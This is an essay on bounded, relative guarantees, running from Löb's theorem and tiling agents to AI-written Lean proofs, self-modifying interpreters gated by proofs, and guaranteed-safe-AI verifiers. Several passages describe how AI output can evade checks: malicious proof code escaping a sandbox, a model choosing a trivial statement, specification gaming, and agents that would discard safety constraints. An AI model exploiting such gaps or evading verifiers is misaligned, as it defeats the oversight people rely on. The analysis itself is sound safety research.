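### Bounded proofs

A real agent can search only for proofs up to some length. For any given n, T can prove that it has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most n symbols. Friedman and Pudlák's lower bound implies that this consistency proof must get longer as n increases, but Pudlák also showed that a proof of length polynomial in n is enough for systems such as Peano arithmetic. Such a proof is far shorter than one that checks every sequence of n symbols, since the number of sequences grows exponentially.

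The short proof works because a proof with n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols. T cannot define truth for all its formulas, but it can for formulas of limited size. It can then show that the axioms of that size are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. The same method proves "if T proves φ in at most n symbols, then φ". An agent can therefore approve a successor that acts only on proofs with at most n symbols, if it has the resources to carry out this proof.

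It cannot extend this approval to every length at once. Andrew Critch proved in 2016 that a form of Löb's theorem holds for bounded proofs. Let φ(k) be a statement about a number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that increases fast enough compared with the number of digits of k. Suppose T proves, for all sufficiently large k,

> If T proves φ(k) in at most f(k) symbols, then φ(k).

Then T proves φ(k) for all sufficiently large k.

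This is consistent with Pudlák's result. Each of his proofs covers one limit, and the proofs get longer as the limit increases. Critch's theorem applies when a single proof covers all large limits. If φ(k) states that some action is safe, an agent that had such a proof would have to approve the action whatever its effects. So an agent needs a new, longer proof each time it wants to trust longer proofs, which is a serious restriction if the successor is supposed to reason at much greater length.

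Bounded forms of Löb's theorem can also be useful. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate when k is large enough, although each may seem to be waiting for the other. Let φ(k) be the statement that both cooperate. If φ(k) has a short enough proof, both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate, so φ(k) is true. By the bounded theorem, T proves φ(k) for all large k. The proof makes φ(k) true because the programs act on it, whereas a proof that an action is safe does not generally make the action safe.

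### Probabilities in place of proofs

Löb's theorem is about proof, and Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that it does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The best-developed theory of such reasoning about mathematics is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as it learns of new proofs. Each probability can be treated as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. No trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy and risks only a limited amount must be able to make unlimited profits at these prices.

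This condition leads to a form of self-trust. Suppose that on day n the inductor estimates the probability of a sentence, given that on some later day it will assign that sentence a probability above 0.9. For large n, the estimate will be at least about 0.9, because a trader could profit if it were persistently lower. This is a probabilistic counterpart of reflection, since the inductor defers to its later probabilities before it has computed them.

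If T is consistent and f is any computable function, even one that grows faster than every primitive recursive function, the probability the inductor also assigns to T having no contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases. Like our confidence in PRA, this depends on experience rather than a consistency proof.

The guarantee is weaker than the one Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted because it is approximate and holds only in the long run. There is no general way to tell when the inductor has become reliable, and Demski and colleagues note that its early beliefs can be almost anything. The self-trust theorem concerns an inductor's own later beliefs, so it does not by itself justify trusting a successor with a different design or different goals.

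### Agents that maximize expected utility

Demski and colleagues use a different notion of trust, in which one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. They sketch theorems about agents that choose actions by expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning about its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $45 on average. Agents that follow the more usual decision theories refuse to pay once they see heads, so before the toss they would want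 to modify themselves into agents that pay. A UDT agent has no need to modify itself, because it would pay anyway.

UDT 1.1 selects a complete policy, with an action for every possible observation. Its theorem assumes only that the world is fair, meaning that results depend on how the agent behaves and not on how it reasons. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The paper treats this result as unsatisfying because one calculation has already fixed every later action, which leaves no later decision to trust, and because a powerful agent could not feasibly plan everything in advance.

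UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent must choose between a green and a red button twice, with no memory of its other choice. It receives $10 if both choices are green, $5 if both are red and otherwise nothing. If it is 80% sure that its other choice will be red, the expected value is $4 for red and $2 for green, so it may choose red both times. It would then have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

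The simplest theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such cases by assuming that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good. The paper calls this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good.

Their main theorem needs five narrower assumptions. Imagine a robot that could rewire itself in the morning so that it will recharge in the evening:

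- **Limited self-modification.** Each act of self-modification changes the response to just one other observation, and cannot force further self-modification.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then recharging anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The robot considers the best combination of a morning and an evening action. It expects to do at least as well by planning to take "whatever evening action is best in combination" as it would by naming that action now.
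- **Action coordination.** The robot is certain that the evening action that looks best by itself is also the one in the best combination.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The robot is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it may not know which action this will produce.

Fairness implies that rewiring is worth no more than the best combination of a morning action without rewiring and an evening action. Faith in joint argmax lets the robot leave the evening action unspecified without expecting a loss. Action coordination implies that the unspecified action is the one UDT 1.0 will choose, and the robot already knows it will follow UDT 1.0. So some morning action without rewiring is at least as good as rewiring.

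This proof satisfies the Vingean principle, at least formally, because the robot does not need to predict its evening action. But the authors call the limits on self-modification severe and think faith in joint argmax is too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also requires the agent to reason about its own expectations, which needs a theory of self-referential probability that they do not supply. An appendix gives a variant with different assumptions about coordination and the value of future choices, but they prefer the main text's version.

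Even if all the assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that the agent has no incentive to change, not that its actions are safe. An agent with harmful goals could also satisfy the theorem.

### Letting the errors average out

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the assumption that the authors doubted most. The original proof still works if the agent may misjudge the value of its future choice by up to ε, but self-modification can then look better than the alternatives by up to ε. The error does not grow in the later steps.

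The paper also shows that learning can reduce the error. If an agent faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and compares its estimates with the rewards it receives, then under further conditions the average amount by which it prefers self-modification approaches zero. One version of the theorem assumes that choosing an action in one situation tells the agent nothing about what it will do in the other. Another assumes instead that the agent commits to trying every combination of actions indefinitely, but less and less often. All versions still assume that self-modification changes only one response.

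An average that approaches zero still allows occasional mistakes. These may be acceptable when the agent can recover from them, but a single irreversible change could remove the property the theorem was meant to preserve. A proof that covers every case would be much more valuable for such one-time decisions.

Demski's current research returns to logical induction. He uses one inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI, and asks when one should trust the other, according to *Abram Demski*, his mentor profile at the research training program MATS. *what comes with cheap math*, a LessWrong post, describes the same approach as a way to ask formally when humans can justifiably trust AI. Garrabrant's self-trust theorem does not cover trust between these two inductors, because they may learn from different evidence and at different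 speeds.

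## What a bounded, relative guarantee for AI would have to state

A finitist can't endorse PRA as a whole, but the reduction of WKL₀ still gives an assurance about a stated class of sentences, provided that PRA is sound. An AI developer could offer an assurance of the same kind. To be as informative as the mathematical one, it would have to answer five questions:

| Question | Answer for the reduction of WKL₀ to PRA |
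|---|---|
| What do we trust from the start? | PRA |
| Which claims does the guarantee cover? | Π⁰₂ sentences |
| What turns untrusted output into something the base can check? | Sieg's function f, which converts WKL₀ proofs into PRA proofs |
| What does this cost? | In the worst case, a super-exponential increase in length |
| Who vouches for the base? | Someone outside it, since PRA can't prove Con(PRA) |

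Nobody appears to have argued for this comparison between reverse mathematics and AI at length in print. It is a suggestion, and it fits some AI systems much better than others.

### AI-written proofs checked in Lean

It fits best when an AI model writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, whoever wrote it, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust the model. No function like f is needed, because the model writes its proof in a form the kernel can check.

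In November 2026, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes how other people rushed to check it. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function of a complex variable, but it is equivalent to a Π⁰₁ sentence. Jeffrey Lagarias found a simple one in 2002. It states that for every positive whole number n, the sum σ(n) of the divisors of n satisfies

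$$\sigma(n)\le H_n+e^{H_n}\ln H_n,\qquad\text{where } H_n=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$$

For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. Lean's logic is far stronger than Z₂, but a reader can accept this sentence without believing in the infinite sets that logic describes. If the logic is consistent, every Π⁰₁ sentence it proves is true, by Hilbert's 1927 argument.

The reader has to trust more than the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. Code that runs while Lean builds a proof can do anything on the user's computer, including changing how Lean interprets the theorem.

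For such proofs, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator. The reader writes the theorem in one file and leaves the proof blank. Comparator then builds the model's file in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do, and compares the two. Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, is a good example of a relative guarantee. If the check succeeds, it promises three things:

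- The model has proved the same statement that the reader wrote.
- The proof uses only axioms that the reader has allowed.
- The kernel accepts the proof.

The page also lists six assumptions. For example, the kernel must be correct, the model's code must not escape the sandbox, and the reader must not have compiled the model's file beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the reader's own file.

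Lean can print the axioms that a proof uses, but this doesn't answer Friedman's question about which axioms the theorem needs. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives the example of a one-line theorem about even numbers. Lean 4.35.0 lists two axioms for it, and Lean 4.36.0 lists those two and the axiom of choice. The theorem and the file are the same, but the proof of a background fact in Lean's library changed. Showing that a theorem needs an axiom still requires proving a reversal.

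The computing resources needed to check a proof depend on its length. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, recounts how Anthropic asked its author to look at a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem. The proof had 13 million lines, and the author's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, mentions another project with over 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of more than a billion. He says the current method of rechecking proofs with separate checkers does not scale to that size.

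### What the check does not cover

Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but, as the Lean Language Reference points out, it can't show that the statement is the intended one. The Xena Project's example is a plausible version of Fermat's last theorem:

$$a^n+b^n\ne c^n\quad\text{for all natural numbers } a,b,c,n \text{ with } n\ge 3$$

In Lean, 0 is a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem if the theorem is stated for all natural numbers. Lean accepts the definition of this false statement, although it would reject any proof of it.

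An error that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds. Suppose we want to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. We ask a model to choose a statement X and prove that the hypothesis is true exactly when X is. We expect X to be "true" or "false", but the model could choose the Riemann hypothesis itself as X. The proof is then trivial, and Lean accepts it. Reservoir therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, whenever a solution may fill in definitions.

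A paper can also claim more than its Lean code proves. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. According to the Xena Project, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the Lean check does not cover the conjecture.

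Checking the statement can be a large task. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and the Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated definitions carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence, since a mistake in one of the groups would probably have made the statement false, but it is not the kind of evidence the kernel provides.

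Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that a formal proof may also differ from the written proof it is supposed to verify. They find such a mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. If the Lean statement is correct, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean proof doesn't verify the written argument. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, even with an oracle for the halting problem. This result concerns translation in general, so it doesn't prevent an expert from checking a particular statement.

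### Who vouches for the checker

The Collatz conjecture states that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with AI assistance, which Lean's kernel accepted because of a bug. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof also passed an independent checker, nanoda, because the version Kumar used had a different bug. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug, and Lean's developers had a fix for theirs within an hour of the formal report.

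This made some people doubt the value of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and then find doesn't work either. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Independent checkers therefore help, but someone looking for weaknesses can sometimes find one in each.

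A better solution is to prove that a checker is correct. Lean now includes one called con-leche, which Anthropic's model Claude wrote under Breitner's supervision. Claude also proved that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of a contradiction. According to de Moura, con-leche checks all of Lean's main mathematical library in about 100 seconds.

The proof assumes that set theory is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since otherwise Lean would prove its own consistency. The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, and there might also be bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a program. Breitner addressed the compiler risk by using AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proving that the translation follows the same algorithm. The same bug is unlikely to occur in both compilers.

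Breitner had first tried a checker that would justify each of its steps in a simpler system based on set theory. This would have shown that each accepted proof was correct without showing that the checker was reliable in general. He gave up this approach because the extra work for each proof made the checker too slow. He instead proved that con-leche is reliable as a whole, assuming that set theory is consistent. A finitist who converts WKL₀ proofs one at a time likewise justifies each proof without showing that WKL₀ is reliable in general. To show that, the finitist would have to assume Con(PRA).

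### Programs that prove each change to themselves

An AI system might modify itself, whereas a Lean proof doesn't change the kernel that checks it. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) suggests that every self-modification should come with a proof. A proposer, which can be an untrusted language model, suggests changes to the system, and a gate accepts or rejects them.

Amin demonstrates this with a programming language in which a program can change its own interpreter, the program that runs it. The gate accepts a change only with a Lean proof that the new interpreter is a conservative extension of the old one, meaning that programs that already worked still give the same results.

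In this language, (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2. The expression (2 3 4) normally has no meaning, because 2 is not an operation. One proposed change would treat a leading number as an instruction to multiply. Then (2 3 4) would be 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, and (+ 1 2) would still be 3, so the gate accepts the change. The gate rejects another proposal, to double every numerical result, because (+ 1 2) would become 6.

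This guarantee holds through any number of changes, because if each version conservatively extends the one before, the latest version conservatively extends the original. The conservation theorem for WKL₀ combines three steps in the same way. The system also avoids the Löbian obstacle as long as it submits each change for checking, since it never has to prove in advance that all future changes will be acceptable.

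However, the gate's own criteria can change if a gate one level higher approves, so the question of trust can arise again at that level. Amin lists the logic of such repeated reflection as an open problem. The guarantee also covers only old behaviour. It doesn't show that the original program was any good, and it establishes little about new abilities, since the gate would presumably also accept a rule under which (2 3 4) is 9.

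### Is a fixed top level enough?

Keeping the top level fixed avoids the problem of changing gates. A participant in an online discussion of tiling argued that this might be enough for AI safety. Suppose the system can't change its basic learning algorithm, but the algorithm is general enough for the system to become very capable. Its designers could then try to prove, or at least argue convincingly, that this one algorithm leads to acceptable behaviour, without needing a theory of agents that rewrite themselves completely.

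Abram Demski, whose work on tiling the previous section described, has two reasons for wanting safety properties that survive self-modification. First, if an AI system would remove its safety constraints whenever it could, its designers are effectively fighting it and must never give it the chance, so it is safer to build constraints that the system would keep. Second, he doubts that designers can be sure the top level will stay fixed. When they don't understand what a learning algorithm has produced, they can't rule out that it contains something like an agent with its own views about self-improvement.

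Demski has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He would rather use probabilities to prove safety properties of a whole system than prove that every action is safe. He also admits that tiling results are still far from yielding practical advice.

For proof checking, a fixed top level seems to be enough. People do change Lean's kernel, and Breitner updates the proof about con-leche when they do, but the model that writes the proofs does not control these changes. If an agent has access to the computers it runs on, keeping the top level fixed depends on the security of those computers as well as on mathematics, and Demski's argument is much stronger.

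### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious scheme in *Towards guaranteed safe AI*. It has three components:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

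Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted a similar plan for its Safeguarded AI programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann explains that the programme originally hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" of this kind. A specification might, for example, limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system did nothing.

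As with Lean, an untrusted AI system can find the proof. Suppose we want to show that a controller keeps a machine stable. We can use a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of the machine, much like its energy, that falls as the machine approaches its resting state. Such a function can be very hard to find, but checking that the number always falls is much easier, so we don't have to trust the AI system that proposed it.

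Most doubts concern the world model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes this approach among its priorities but notes that such models "remain challenging to construct". Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions do not guarantee a model's safety. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or feedback, and lead to unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more hopeful. It cites research in which AI systems learned world models with measurable error, but it presents fully analysable models as a goal for future work.

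Another objection is based on incompleteness. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed verifier can recognize everything that complies with a safety policy if the cases can be arbitrarily complex. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about gatekeepers for AI agents. This objection has limited force, because it implies that a reliable verifier will reject some safe systems but not that it will accept unsafe ones. PRA also fails to prove some true Π⁰₁ sentences, and mathematicians still use the ones it proves.

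ARIA has since redirected the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI models were improving so fast that training special ones for the scheme no longer seemed worthwhile. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to tools for modelling and verification, and widened the range of systems these tools should cover. Ammann adds that an international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

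Software is a good place to start. It has an exact mathematical description, so verification projects can state many of their most important claims without a model of society or human behaviour. An earlier American programme had also shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by security testers, even on a manned helicopter. In April 2026, the messaging service Signal and two other organizations announced a plan to verify Signal's protocol and code in Lean (de Moura 2026, *Lean*).

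### Where the comparison is weakest

The comparison with reverse mathematics becomes less convincing as the claims move further from mathematics. A Π⁰₁ sentence has an exact meaning, but there is no agreed way to express "this system is harmless" as a formula. Specifications also involve choices about how much risk is acceptable and to whom, and Ammann considers how the people affected should make these choices an open problem. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, she writes, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Even a one-line statement of Fermat's last theorem can contain a mistake, and a formal definition of harm is likely to contain mistakes that are much harder to notice.

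Even with a perfect specification, a guarantee would depend on the world model. PRA makes no predictions, so no observation can show that its account of the numbers is out of date. But suppose a controller is proved to keep a power grid stable, using a model in which at most one line fails at a time. If a storm brings down two lines, the proof is still correct but no longer applies to the grid. Ammann's programme therefore includes a plan to compare incoming observations with the model while a system is running. This can reveal a failed assumption, though perhaps too late to prevent harm.

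The guarantees also differ in coverage. Conservation applies to every WKL₀ proof of a Π⁰₂ sentence, including proofs that nobody has written yet. A guarantee for an AI agent usually covers only what passes through a checkpoint. For example, *Containment Verification* (2026) covers only actions that pass through a verified interface, not whether the agent is truthful or manipulative.

Another difference is that an AI system may search for gaps in a guarantee. Sieg's function f works for every WKL₀ proof, even one written to defeat it. But if a specification leaves out something important, a system that is good at meeting specifications may exploit the omission, just as a model could answer the question about the Riemann hypothesis by repeating it. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but an agent can exploit a bad specification without any bug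 in Lean.

AI guarantees also have no established counterpart to reversals. A safety proof shows that its assumptions are sufficient, but some may be unnecessary, and a different proof might rely on weaker ones. To show that an assumption is necessary, researchers would have to derive it from the safety claim using only a weak set of background assumptions. This would be most useful for assumptions about the world, because it would tell developers which ones they can't avoid by finding a better proof. But it would first require a formal statement of the safety claim, which is missing for "harmless".
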